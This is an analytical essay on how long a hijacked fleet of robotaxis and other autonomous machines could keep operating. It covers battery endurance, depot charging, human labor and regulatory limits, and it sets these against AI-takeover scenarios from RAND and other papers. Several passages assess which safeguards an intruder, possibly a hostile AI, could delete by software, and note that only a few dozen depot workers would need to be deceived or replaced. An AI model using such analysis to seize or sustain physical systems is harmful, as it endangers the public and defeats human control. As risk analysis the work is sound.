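# How Long a Hijacked Fleet of Civilian Machines Could Keep Running: Energy, Upkeep, Networks and People

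## What would it mean to seize a fleet of civilian machines, and what keeps one running?

Robotaxis are cars that carry paying passengers with no driver on board. Like driverless trucks and delivery drones, they are civilian machines that move people or goods under software control, and one company usually runs many of them as a fleet. The company supplies the software, decides where the machines may go, and pays for the staff and buildings needed to charge, clean and repair them.

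A seized fleet is a set of such machines that an intruder controls instead of their owner. The intruder could be a person or a government. In writing on AI risk, it is often a hostile AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not want and acts against people to achieve them. The intruder might crash the machines, block roads with them, or make them carry something dangerous.

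After breaking in, an intruder would still have to keep the machines running, which is a separate and much more mundane problem. Electric cars need charging, tires wear out, and somebody has to wipe dirt off the sensors.

### Who has described the scenario, and who doubts it

The idea of turning civilian machines against people is older than the idea of an AI doing it. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists terrorists who repurpose commercial systems, for instance by using drones or autonomous vehicles to deliver explosives and cause crashes. These attackers are human, and autonomy lets them act from a distance, even where nobody can communicate with the machine. TechRadar's article on the report, *Researchers warn that AI could turn self-driving cars, drones into weapons*, highlighted a scenario involving a whole fleet, in which hackers slightly change what the software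 accepts as a stop sign and every car on one company's server begins to ignore traffic law.

In later texts, the attacker is an AI and the hijacked machines are mostly humanoid robots rather than cars. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a "simple path to catastrophe" in which an AI hacks humanoid robots of the kind that several technology firms are prototyping for warehouses, factories and homes. The AI immediately gains leverage in the physical world, subdues resistance, and then gradually rebuilds infrastructure under its own control. The paper presents this as one simplified baseline and notes that other plans could be faster and rely less on robots.

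RAND, an American policy research organization, has published the work closest to the fleet scenario. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (April 2025), its researchers warned that a single software update might put millions of robots in the service of adversaries who have advanced AI. The Sociable, a technology news site, described how that could look, with autonomous vehicles swerving into oncoming traffic and drones diving at people. RAND later built a crisis exercise around the idea. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which participants played the US president's senior national security officials and had to recommend a response.

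These texts partly answer the old objection that a computer cannot hurt anyone because it has no arms or legs. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, an online essay, argues that fairly straightforward advances in drones, robots and other mundane weapons would be enough to kill people en masse. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* cites Nick Bostrom's list of what a superintelligent system might do, which includes hacking into human-built software across the world. The fleets of driverless cars already on the street run on such software.

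Some of the doubts come from the same people who raise the alarm. RAND's researchers also wrote that in most contexts the benefits of robots will likely outweigh the risks, and that existing security practices for machines under computer control could mitigate those risks, but only if operators apply them properly. Whether an AI could get the fuel, parts and labor it needs without human cooperation is also in dispute.

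A seized robotaxi fleet therefore combines the machines of the 2018 report with the attacker of the later ones, and this matters for endurance. A humanoid robot has hands, so in principle it could plug in another robot or change its battery. A car can't do either, so an AI that took over today's road fleets would get fast, heavy machines that can do almost none of their own upkeep.

### A robotaxi's working day

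Waymo, the driverless-car subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, has published more about its routine than most companies, and reporters have filled in some of the rest. This account of one car's day combines sources from different years, so some details may have changed.

The day starts at a depot, where the operator charges, cleans, inspects and repairs its vehicles. Technicians check the sensors and other self-driving hardware. Waymo's *Getting ready for more early riders in Phoenix*, a 2018 post about its operations center in Chandler, Arizona, compares this work to the checks on an aircraft before takeoff. Dispatchers decide how many cars should be on the road. Then the car leaves and starts taking trips.

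A Waymo car makes many short trips a day. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, puts Waymo at 6 million driverless miles and over half a million trips a week in November 2026. Spread over the 4,488 vehicles that Waymo recalled that month, that is about 190 miles and 16 trips per car per day. Working cars must average more, because some of the 4,488 will be in the workshop or on test duty at any time. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) gives over 14 million trips and over 3.8 million hours of riding, or roughly 16 minutes a trip if the hours count each trip once and not each passenger. At that length, 16 trips take a little over four hours. The car spends much of the rest of the day driving empty to the next pickup, waiting and charging.

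Now and then the car meets a situation it cannot resolve alone. In Waymo's example, the car detects that the road ahead is closed, may stop, and sends a request to a team Waymo calls fleet response. A team member looks at the scene and confirms the closure. The car's software then chooses a way around, and staff can share the closure with the other cars so that they avoid the street. In this kind of help, called remote assistance, the person advises the car but does not drive it. A separate team helps riders, who might want to change their destination or have left a bag behind.

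The city can intervene too. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo's investments in San Francisco may be paying off*, apparently from spring 2024, Waymo built a system that lets the San Francisco fire department draw a geofence, a digital boundary, around a fire so the cars route themselves away from it. Waymo also made it easier for a firefighter to get into the driver's seat and take over. The department's deputy chief of operations thought the geofence worked pretty well but still took some manual effort on both sides.

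Waymo's fleet is all-electric. When a car's battery runs low, it drives itself back to the depot, finds an open charger, shows a "low battery" icon on its dome and waits for a technician to plug it in. When Understanding AI visited, Waymo presented cars driving themselves to chargers as a recent innovation, because the company no longer had to pay people to move them around the lot. The depot could charge 38 cars at once, two at each of its 19 charging stations. People also clean and repair the cars. Waymo says an outside contractor, Moove, helps keep its US fleet clean and running, so the fleet relies partly on another firm's workers.

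### How large the fleets are

Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, calls Waymo the clear leader among US robotaxi companies. Its exact fleet size is hard to determine. In blog posts up to late October 2026, Waymo announces new cities and vehicles but gives no fleet total.

The best figures for fleet size come from safety recalls, because a company that recalls vehicles has to report how many to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Reuters' *Waymo procède au rappel de plus de 4 000 véhicules* reported, based on the agency's notices, that Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles in November 2026 over two software faults. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, interprets each recall as covering Waymo's entire national fleet, including cars with the fifth and sixth generations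 of its driving system.

In June the number was 3,871, according to NHTSA (2026). FutureSearch compares the two figures and calculates growth of about 16%. That is probably too high, because the June figure comes from a recall that covered only fifth-generation systems and would have missed any sixth-generation cars already on the road. FutureSearch also reports service in 15 cities by late October. Waymo's posts confirm many of these cities individually but don't give a total.

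The cars are not spread evenly. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, passes on a Bloomberg breakdown from 1 September:

| Metropolitan area | Waymo vehicles, 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| San Francisco | over 1,200 |
| Los Angeles | over 900 |
| Phoenix | over 500 |
| Austin | over 300 |
| Atlanta | over 200 |
| Miami | over 200 |

Most of the other cities had around a hundred cars or fewer. For endurance, the number of cars in each city matters more than the total, because a car in San Francisco can't use a depot in Phoenix.

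Much larger fleets may be coming. Stumpf cites a report by the news outlet Semafor that Waymo wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. The 2026 target looks doubtful because Waymo would have to add about 3,500 cars in the roughly six weeks after the November count, while the two recall filings suggest that it added at most about 600 between June and November.

A fleet's size matters to the seizure scenario mainly because one company controls every vehicle in it. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which concerned robotaxis that set off again while a school bus still had its red lights flashing, Waymo stated that it owned every affected vehicle and that all of them had already received the corrected software. Fixing cars without a trip to a dealer is a safety advantage over ordinary recalls, but it also raises the concern RAND's researchers had,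 that whoever controls the updates could control every car that receives them.

### Physical limits, software rules and human labor

Several different things keep a robotaxi within bounds, and they would not all survive a change of command.

A physical limit is one that no software change can remove, such as a flat tire. The car may still drive on it for a while, but neither Waymo nor an intruder can repair the tire by sending the car new instructions.

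A software rule is a limit that exists only because somebody programmed it into the machine. In November 2026, for example, Waymo's cars stopped using freeways. Rivers reports that three of the cars had driven into an active construction zone, and that a day later another had tried to overtake police officers who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California's motor vehicle department then barred the company from the state's freeways, and Waymo withdrew its cars from freeways nationwide. The cars had the same motors and sensors as before, and they stayed off freeways only because Waymo had programmed them to. An intruder who controlled the software could remove that restriction.

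Software rules also fail without an intruder. Waymo issued its school-bus correction in late 2025, yet NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 of the company's cars over continued violations. Most of these violations came after the company said it had deployed the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. In the roadblock incident, the overtaking car used the shoulder, despite whatever rules it had about police and shoulders, until officers physically blocked that lane.

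The remaining kind of dependence is on human labor. A car can find a charger and park at it, but a person has to plug it in. This limits the fleet only as long as people withhold the work. Technicians can refuse once they know that somebody has seized the fleet, but until then they will probably keep plugging cars in. An AI might also find other workers. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) includes the possibility that rogue AIs would hire people for physical labor and even for armed protection of their hardware.

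Some everyday behavior combines software rules, which an intruder could delete, with needs that would remain, so the evidence is easy to misread. A software rule determines when a car stops taking passengers and heads for a charger, and the operator sets it to leave some margin before the battery is empty. An intruder could ignore the margin and drive some extra miles, but the car would then run out of power away from a charger. Similarly, a car at a blocked road waits for human advice because of a rule. An intruder could delete that rule, but the car would then lose the human judgment it was waiting for, and the road would still be blocked.

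A robotaxi that stops in the street during ordinary service may be unable to continue, or its designers may have programmed it to stop in that situation. The stop alone is therefore weak evidence of how a seized robotaxi would behave.

### One attack or a long campaign

How much these limits matter depends on how long the intruder needs the machines. A single attack takes minutes or hours. In a fictional example from the 2018 report on malicious use, a cleaning robot slips in among a ministry's own robots and sweeps corridors with them until it recognizes the finance minister. That attack takes one working machine and one opportunity, as does swerving a car into oncoming traffic. Whoever seized a robotaxi fleet in the middle of the day would get cars with charge in their batteries and recently checked tires and sensors, so neither charge nor wear would limit a short attack.

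The limits would still somewhat weaken a short attack, since cars on the charger start with less energy and those in the workshop may not start at all. But withdrawing chargers, parts and staff works slowly, so it will hardly affect an attack that is over by evening.

An intruder running a campaign of days or weeks would have to keep the cars charged. In normal service, Waymo's cars average about 1,300 miles each per week, several times what any electric car on sale can cover on one charge. Each car therefore has to reach a charger several times a week, and at present a technician is there each time. The cars also need cleaning and repairs. A fleet that loses its depots can keep up its normal pace only until the batteries run down.

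In the more ambitious AI takeover scenarios, an intruder would need seized machines that still work a week later. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a struggle for control that might be long, since power takes time to accrue. RAND used the word "insurgency" for its exercise, and an insurgency by definition lasts longer than an afternoon. The AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* has to hold on while it rebuilds infrastructure.

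A machine can still do harm after it runs out of energy, though. A robotaxi weighs around two tons, and one with an empty battery across a traffic lane or in front of a fire station blocks the way until somebody moves it. The San Francisco area alone has over 1,200 robotaxis, so clearing them could take a great deal of towing.

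## How long can a machine run on one charge or one tank?

Once nobody recharges a machine, the time it has left depends on how much energy it carries and how fast it uses that energy. An electric car uses energy in two ways. Moving takes a certain amount per kilometer. Computers, sensors and climate control take a certain amount per hour, even when the car is standing still, and this hourly amount is the stationary draw. Together they give a simple formula:

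> running time = usable energy × state of charge ÷ (stationary draw + energy per kilometer × average speed)

The state of charge is the fraction of a battery's usable energy that is left, so a half-full battery has a state of charge of 0.5. Usable energy is a little less than the advertised battery capacity because electric cars keep some energy in reserve to protect the cells.

Jaguar advertised the I-Pace, an electric SUV that Waymo has used in large numbers, with a 90 kWh battery. This estimate assumes that 84 kWh is usable, that the car needs 0.2 kWh to move one kilometer, that it averages 25 km/h in city traffic, including stops, and that it draws 2.5 kW even when stationary. Moving takes another 0.2 × 25 = 5 kW, for a total of 7.5 kW. A full battery then lasts 84 ÷ 7.5, or about 11 hours, and a half-full one lasts under 6. On a full battery the car covers about 280 km (174 miles). The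 average Waymo car drives 190 miles a day, so on these assumptions it uses more than a full battery every day.

Driving slowly makes the battery last longer but takes the car less far, so whoever controls a seized fleet has to choose between running time and distance on each charge. At 10 km/h the same car would run for almost 19 hours and cover only 187 km. At 50 km/h it would run for under 7 hours and cover 336 km. Standing still, it would last about 34 hours.

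The formula is less accurate on highways because it treats energy per kilometer as fixed, while air resistance rises steeply with speed. In *Automation is no barrier to light vehicle electrification*, Mohan, Sripad and colleagues (2019) simulated an automated Tesla Model 3 second by second through standard driving patterns. The car used roughly a fifth to a quarter more energy per mile in mixed city and highway driving than in the city alone.

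### How much power the computers and sensors use

The 2.5 kW figure is the least certain of the four assumed numbers. Peltonen (2026) notes in *From Smarter to Hungrier* that few academic papers measure a vehicle's energy use from the software side, and the existing figures differ by a factor of more than ten.

Peltonen's own measurement is at the bottom of the range. In a lab, one lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), a stereo camera, two thermal cameras and an Nvidia computer suited to vehicles together drew 85 W with the computer idle and 108 W with it at 40% load. Under load, the lidar drew 42 W and the computer 35 W. A working robotaxi almost certainly draws more, because it carries several lidars and many more cameras, and its computer has to recognize pedestrians and plan a path, while the lab computer only read the sensor data and saved it to a disk.

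For computers that drive the vehicle, Peltonen cites estimates of 130 to 750 W for one of Nvidia's automotive platforms and 800 to 1,000 W for the computing in a robotaxi. The estimates come from company representatives and people who follow the industry, and no independent academic has checked them.

Mohan and colleagues used the specifications of individual parts and earlier estimates to arrive at 30 to 150 W for sensors and communications and 150 to 1,000 W for computing, or 180 to 1,150 W in total. They warned that the computing figure could be higher if regulators required backup systems or if the cooling estimate was too low. *Computing Systems for Autonomous Driving* (2020), a survey from the following year, estimates that a system with a 500 W computer draws more than 1,000 W once sensors, antennas and storage are included, and almost 2,000 W if the car carries a duplicate of the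 whole system.

So the assumed 2.5 kW equals the draw of a fully duplicated 2020-era system plus about 500 W for climate control and everything else. That is probably too high for a recent car in mild weather, but air conditioning on a hot afternoon in Phoenix could raise the car's power use to that level.

Peltonen gives 15 to 20 kWh per 100 km for moving an ordinary electric car. At 25 km/h, the lower figure plus Mohan and colleagues' lowest stationary draw comes to 3.9 kW, which 84 kWh could supply for about 21 hours. The higher figure plus the survey's 2 kW comes to 7 kW, or 12 hours. The simulated Model 3, with a 500 W computer and a roof lidar, used 221 Wh per mile in the city. Its 80 kWh battery would take it about 360 miles, or some 19 hours at the simulation's average speed of around 30 km/h, which is within the same range. But the Model 3 is a light sedan, and the simulation ignores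 hills, which are common in San Francisco. Even so, the 11 hours in the worked example is cautious, and a real robotaxi might well manage 15.

The computers in an automated electric car add more to its energy use per kilometre at low speed, because they run for the whole trip and the trip takes longer. Peltonen calculates that an extra 1,000 W adds about 5% to a car's energy use, which is right for a car that covers 100 km in one hour. A robotaxi at 25 km/h needs four hours for the same distance, so its computers use 4 kWh instead of 1 and add 20% or more. In Mohan and colleagues' simulations, automation with lidar reduced the car's range by a median of 9% on the mixed route and 14% in the city.

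The uncertainty about the stationary draw matters most for a parked car. If the draw is 180 W instead of 2.5 kW, a robotaxi could drive about five hours longer, but a parked one with its systems on would last 19 days instead of a day and a half. Any estimate of how long seized cars could sit in the road with their computers running therefore depends almost entirely on the stationary draw, which operators do not publish.

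### San Francisco, July 4, 2026

On one night in 2026, Waymo cars ran out of battery in public, which allows a rough check of the formula.

San Francisco held a fireworks show at the Golden Gate Bridge on Saturday, July 4. More than 100,000 people came to the northern part of the city, far more than the organizers had expected, according to KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* (2026). The bridge was closed, and traffic stopped when the crowd tried to go home. Some drivers near the Marina District were still at a standstill after 1:30 a.m., according to KTVU's *Gridlock, fog frustrate many in San Francisco on July 4*.

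Many of the Waymo cars were in the Presidio, a park and former army post next to the bridge. Videos showed them in long lines, blocking the road at random and stuck in a roundabout, according to Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I’m home*. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, adds that large numbers of them seemed to have stalled on an important connecting road. KQED published a visitor's photograph of part of another group, in which more than 30 cars blocked the show's only parking area for hours.

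Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state that the cars were struggling with the growing crowds even before the fireworks began and were immobile in travel lanes by the end of the show. His letter, quoted in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026), also mentions city shuttles trapped in the same gridlock.

Reports disagree on how many cars were involved and how long they stood:

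- ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) counts dozens of stranded cars in the Presidio, and one witness saw about 20 get stuck.
- Clark (2026), in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, has around a dozen affected.
- Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis disabled and towed during San Francisco's July 4 gridlock*, has more than a dozen "seemingly disabled", many of them I-Paces. A driver behind them waited close to two hours before crews hauled the dead cars away.
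- BGR's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (2026) says that people saw cars sitting still for as long as 20 minutes and that clearing them took several hours.
- According to NBC Palm Springs (2026), witnesses watched several robotaxis sit motionless for hours.

Nobody has published a count of the flat batteries. Waymo declined to tell KQED how many cars had problems or how many its staff had to move by hand. The press mostly wrote "several" or "multiple", and the "dozen" in Clark and Alvarez refers to cars that were stuck or looked disabled. Counting tow trucks would not give the number either, because some cars were towed only for standing in the way too long. Parking officials organized that towing, according to Underscore SF's *SF's fleet of self driving cars prove their biggest ops are fireworks* (2026).

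Waymo said extreme congestion had disrupted several of its vehicles. It told KQED that many drove off by themselves when the traffic cleared, but others ran out of charge while idling and needed a tow. In a statement to another outlet, quoted in The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026), the company blamed the crowds and unplanned road closures and said the cars had stayed fully autonomous throughout. Clark notes that as of July 8 Waymo had said nothing about the event on its own channels. No report gives any car's state of charge when it got stuck or when it shut down.

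BGR reports that the cars ran out of battery, stopped and caused the gridlock. Waymo's account, in which the gridlock came first, is more plausible. Lurie's letter describes the cars as already stuck by the end of the show, and many of them drove away later, which a car with a flat battery can't do. Many people in the area also lost cell service, which may have kept some cars standing still, since a car that needs advice from remote staff may wait for it.

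### Does the formula fit?

A stationary car drawing 2.5 kW can run for about 34 hours on a full 84 kWh battery. The jam lasted a few hours, about five at most based on the reports. In five hours, the car would have used 12.5 kWh, or 15% of its battery. A car that went flat in that time must have had 15% or less when it got stuck, or used more than 2.5 kW.

The second explanation can't explain much. To empty even a half-full battery in five hours, a car would have to use 8.4 kW, more than the 7.5 kW it needs to drive around the city. Inching forward does use some power. Peltonen cites 400 W for power steering, heaters may have been running on a cold, foggy night, and computers probably use more power in a crowd. Perhaps all this brought a stuck car to 4 kW. It would then use 20 kWh in five hours, or 24% of the battery, so its charge would still have had to be low to begin with.

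Some cars will probably be low on battery at the end of a busy day. A car stuck in a jam can't get back to the depot, and while it waits it uses up the charge reserved for that trip. If the jam lasts long enough, the battery runs out a few miles from the charger.

A rough calculation can check whether this would produce the right number of flat cars. If 50 cars were stuck, with their charge spread evenly between 10% and 90%, one in sixteen would have had 15% or less, so about three would have gone flat in five hours at 2.5 kW. At 4 kW, eight or nine would have. Either number could reasonably be called "several". If a dozen batteries did die, the cars must have started with less charge, been stuck for longer, or used more power than assumed here.

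The cars may not have been quite empty. Waymo may program them to shut down with a little energy left, to protect the battery or keep the doors working. If so, a software rule partly stopped them, though it held back only the last few kilowatt-hours. The night in the Presidio also shows that a car can lose its chance to recharge long before its battery is empty, because other cars are in the way.

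### Why a fleet fades gradually

At any moment the cars in a fleet have different amounts of charge, since some have just left the depot and others are about to go back. If charging stopped, they would run out one after another over many hours.

A fleet of 1,000 cars would be slightly smaller than the one Waymo had in the San Francisco area in September 2026. A car driving at 25 km/h uses 7.5 kW, or 8.9% of its battery per hour. If the cars' charge is again spread evenly from 10% to 90%, and all of them are on the road when charging stops and keep driving at that speed, the emptiest run out after a little over an hour. The fleet then loses about 112 cars an hour until the fullest run out, just after the tenth hour. Cars that stand still with everything switched on use 2.5 kW and last three times as long.

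| Hours after charging stops | Cars left if all keep driving | Cars left if all stand still |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 902 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 679 | 976 |
| 6 | 455 | 902 |
| 8 | 232 | 827 |
| 10 | 9 | 753 |
| 12 | 0 | 679 |
| 24 | 0 | 232 |

Half of the driving cars run out of energy after 5.6 hours, and half of the standing cars after about 17. With the lowest sourced power figures (3.9 kW in total), half of the driving cars would run out after almost 11 hours and the last one after about 19. Under either estimate, an intruder who kept the whole fleet moving would have few or no cars still running the next day.

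This curve depends heavily on the time of day. If the operator charges most of its cars overnight, a fleet seized at six in the morning starts with fuller batteries and stays almost complete for most of the working day. It then shrinks faster, because the batteries started at similar levels and run out at about the same time. If all 1,000 cars started with full batteries, all would still be driving after 11 hours and none after 12. A fleet seized late in the evening, after a day of heavy use, would begin to shrink almost at once.

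Some cars would also be in heavy traffic and others on open roads, and older batteries would hold less charge. These differences would blur the steps in the table without moving the midpoint much. The results would depart further from the model if an intruder parked part of the fleet with its computers off to use later. Those cars would keep most of their charge for a long time, but they would only take up space until they were used.

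### Trucks, drones, tractors and robots

The same formula applies to other machines, but the balance between moving and merely being switched on is very different.

Small robots use much of their energy on computing. *Power-Efficient Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) measured a small wheeled robot that used 30 to 90 W. The motors took only 17% to 55% of that, and the graphics processor that ran its software took more than 30%, so slowing down saves such a robot comparatively little.

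Machines with legs also use energy to stay upright. *Cellular-enabled Collaborative Robots Planning and Operations for Search-and-Rescue Scenarios* (2024) found that the Unitree GO1, a robot dog, used four times as much energy standing as lying down. A humanoid robot probably also uses extra energy to stand, because it has to balance on two legs.

Delivery drones are the extreme case because they use a great deal of power even when hovering. To save energy, they have to land.

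A diesel truck can run much longer than a robotaxi. A typical American highway truck carries 240 gallons and gets 6.5 miles to the gallon, so it can go about 1,560 miles, or 26 hours nonstop at 60 mph. Idling burns roughly 0.8 gallons an hour, so the same tanks would last about 12 days at a standstill. A battery truck's endurance is much closer to a robotaxi's. Tesla advertises 500 miles for the long-range version of its Semi, which is about 8 hours of highway driving.

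The other figures in the table are also makers' claims. Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company, has claimed a round trip of about 12 miles at up to 65 mph. Serve Robotics, which runs delivery robots on sidewalks, has advertised 48 miles and 14 hours for its third generation. Monarch has claimed up to 14 hours for its electric tractor, the MK-V. Figure has claimed about 5 hours for its humanoid robot, and Unitree has claimed about 2 hours for its small humanoid, the G1.

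| Machine | Distance on one charge or tank | Running time | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi, worked example | 174 miles | 11 hours | assumed values |
| Robotaxi, simulated Model 3 in the city | about 360 miles | about 19 hours | Mohan and colleagues |
| Battery truck (Tesla Semi, long range) | 500 miles | about 8 hours at 60 mph | maker's range |
| Diesel truck | about 1,560 miles | 26 hours at 60 mph | assumed values |
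| Delivery drone (Wing) | about 12 miles | about 11 minutes at 65 mph | maker's range and speed |
| Sidewalk robot (Serve) | 48 miles | 14 hours | maker's claim |
| Tractor (Monarch MK-V) | not applicable | up to 14 hours | maker's claim |
| Humanoid robot (Figure) | not applicable | about 5 hours | maker's claim |
| Humanoid robot (Unitree G1) | not applicable | about 2 hours | maker's claim |

Makers usually quote the best case, with a new battery and light work. The tractor would run for much less than 14 hours if it were pulling a plow through heavy soil, and a drone carrying a package into the wind will not reach its full range.

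Apart from the diesel truck, every machine in the table would stop within a day of continuous work, and most would stop within a single shift. The truck could cross half the United States before it needed fuel, so a seized fleet of diesel trucks would be the hardest to wait out. The humanoid robots run for only two to five hours on a charge, so even if they took over plugging in machines at a depot, they would have to keep recharging themselves.

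## Can a fleet recharge or refuel without people?

The running times above assume no recharging or refueling. A robotaxi can drive itself to a charger, and charging needs no attention once the cable is connected. But as of late October 2026, both Waymo and Tesla still relied on people to plug in their driverless cars.

### Charging at a depot, step by step

After a car parks at an open charger, a technician plugs it in. The car and the charger exchange data through the cable, set a voltage and a current, and lock the plug in place. The battery charges more slowly as it fills, so busy sites usually stop charging well short of 100%. The technician then unplugs the car, and somebody often cleans it before it leaves.

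Recharging needs people only to plug in and unplug the vehicles, which takes little skill. At Waymo's depot in San Francisco's Bayview district, contractors do both. *Take a look inside Waymo's largest robotaxi depot* (2026) describes staff from Transdev and other contractors connecting the chargers and cleaning the interiors.

A charging car needs someone to unplug it. If it drove off with the cable attached, it would probably break the cable or its own charging port, and with a broken port it could not charge again until somebody repaired it. If an intruder took over a fleet while a third of it was charging, those cars would either have to wait for someone to unplug them or leave on what might be their last charge.

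### How many cars a depot can send back out

A depot's output depends on how many plugs it has and how long each car occupies one:

> cars per hour = number of plugs ÷ (charging time + changeover time)

The depot that Understanding AI visited on Toland Street in San Francisco has 38 plugs, and it could keep about 255 Waymo cars moving day and night if each plug served one car an hour. Waymo's Jaguar I-Pace can accept at most about 100 kW. Charging it from 20% to 80% takes about 50 kWh, or 50 minutes at an assumed average of 60 kW. If parking, waiting for the technician and unplugging take another 10 minutes, each car needs an hour at the plug. The 38 cars leaving each hour would each have gained enough energy for 6.7 hours of city driving at 7.5 kW.

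Two or three depots the size of Toland Street could charge Waymo's whole San Francisco area fleet if they ran around the clock. An average Waymo car drives 190 miles a day, which takes about 92 kWh on the same assumptions, or nearly two charging sessions. For 1,200 cars, that is roughly 2,200 sessions a day, or 90 an hour.

If one person needs four minutes to plug in and unplug a car, including the walk, six people on duty could do it for the entire area. An operator could easily withdraw this labor because there are only a few dozen people to call, but an intruder would also need to deceive or replace only that many.

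Published figures for individual sites are patchy:

| Site | Charging capacity | Cars served |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, Toland Street, San Francisco | 38 cars at once | dozens on site in spring 2024 |
| Waymo, two lots on Broadway, Santa Monica | not given | 56 |
| Tesla, East St. Elmo Road, Austin (planned) | 48 fast chargers, later 80 wireless pads | not given |
| Revel, Brooklyn | 25 stalls, 7 megawatts | ride-hail cars with human drivers |

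Uber said in February 2026 that it would invest over $100 million in charging hubs for autonomous vehicles, starting with the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Dallas, according to Tesla Mag's *Recharge des robotaxis*.

In Axios' *What's next in robotaxis*, the head of Moove's autonomous vehicle business, which manages Waymo's cars in Phoenix, says a mid-tier city market needs four to six sites for charging and service. Brett Hauser, chief executive of the depot builder Voltera, says one depot has a power supply of 4 to 12 megawatts. Voltera's own ten sites total 40 megawatts, an average of 4 each, which is the bottom of that range.

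If a tenth of the electricity is lost on the way into the battery, each 50 kWh session takes about 55 kWh from the grid. A 4-megawatt depot could charge about 70 cars an hour if it had enough plugs, and four such depots could keep almost 2,000 cars moving. Austin had just over 300 Waymo cars in September 2026, so power and plugs would not limit a seized fleet of today's size if its depots kept working normally.

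Both men work for companies that sell this infrastructure, so they have some interest in a high estimate. Even if the true number is lower, a city's whole fleet depends on a few sites. Operators can't simply hide these sites in the countryside because, as George explains in *Waymo Has A Charging Problem* (2025), every mile between the depot and the service area uses up range and earns nothing.

### Santa Monica's order to stop overnight charging

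Santa Monica has tried to stop Waymo from charging its robotaxis, but only at night and only because of noise. Waymo uses two outdoor lots run by Voltera at 1222 and 1310 Broadway, next to homes and apartment buildings. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo’s noisy Santa Monica charging stations ordered to close overnight* (2026), contractors clean and service Waymo's 56 cars there while they charge.

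Neighbors of Waymo's lots complained of humming, flashing lights, alley traffic and beeping from reversing cars. In court documents quoted by Santa Monica Lookout's *Waymo Can Operate Lots Overnight for Now* (2026), they compared living there to living in a "mini-Las Vegas" or next door to a spaceship. Waymo planted shrubs, dimmed most of the cars' lights at night and worked with federal regulators on a quieter beep.

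In November 2025, the City Council voted 6–0 to demand that the lots stop operating overnight. Waymo kept them open and sued the city in December, and the city sued back a week later. On July 27, 2026, a judge barred Waymo from using the lots between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. until the trial. An appeals court paused that ban on August 14, before hearing the city's side, and Waymo went back to charging around the clock.

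Hall (2026) reports the latest step, which came in September. *Court Rules for Waymo in Santa Monica Legal Dispute* (2026) quotes an order that only suspends the ban while the appeal continues, although the article describes the ban as overturned. The ban was therefore in force for 18 days, about eight months after the council's vote.

That delay is weak evidence of how quickly depots could be closed in an emergency. Waymo fought the order because it wanted its cars on the road, whereas a company that had lost control of its fleet would presumably want its depots closed as quickly as possible.

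Waymo argued that it could not serve Santa Monica overnight without the lots. The judge found no competent evidence for this, because Waymo could use cars it had charged during the day. The assumptions above support his finding, since they imply that 56 cars need about 100 charging sessions a day, which six plugs could fit into the remaining 17 hours. Waymo could also charge cars elsewhere in Los Angeles, where it had over 900 cars.

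A partial shutdown of charging would therefore do little to a seized fleet, because the cars would use spare plugs and spare hours to charge at other places or times. People would have to stop nearly all charging in a city before the fleet began to shrink.

### Charging without hands

Several companies are trying to charge electric cars without anyone plugging them in. Their progress matters because a depot that needs no staff to do this would keep charging a seized fleet for as long as it had electricity.

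Robot arms can plug in cars in place of a technician. Rocsys, a Dutch-American company, presented one for robotaxi fleets in April 2026. The arm moves along a rail, finds the charging port with cameras and plugs in the cable, and one installation can serve up to ten cars. Rocsys claims that it works more than 99.9% of the time in any light or weather. Tesla Mag reports that the company aims for large-scale use from 2027 with a robotaxi partner it has not named. At Waymo and Tesla, people still plug in the cars. Tesla has talked about building its own charging arm for about a decade, and its managers now say they hope that Optimus, the company's humanoid robot, will soon do the job.

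Wireless charging needs no cable. A coil in a pad on the ground passes energy to a coil under the car, which only has to park in the right place. Link Transit, a bus agency in Wenatchee, Washington, has charged electric buses this way since 2018.

Tesla wants to charge its Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, only by wireless pad. The car finds the pad by Bluetooth and lines itself up using short-range radio signals, for which US regulators granted Tesla the necessary waiver in February 2026. In a 2024 video, a Cybercab charged at up to 25 kW, which would fill its battery of about 48 kWh in roughly two hours. At that speed, the 80 pads planned for Austin could fill about 40 cars an hour with nobody on duty, close to the number that the Toland Street depot can partly recharge by cable.

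None of this was in regular use for robotaxis by the fall of 2026. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported in *特斯拉规划奥斯汀混合式充电枢纽，兼顾V4超充与Cybercab未来无线充电需求* (2026) that Tesla plans to open the Austin site with 48 ordinary fast chargers and add wireless charging pads in a second phase. Its October article, *特斯拉计划用 Optimus 人形机器人给 Robotaxi 插拔充电枪，终极目标是无线充电*, describes the current routine. Tesla employees at a public charging station in Austin plug each Cybercab in through a port hidden in its rear bumper, and they move the car closer if it stops too far from the charger. IT之家 doubts that wireless charging will arrive in 2027.

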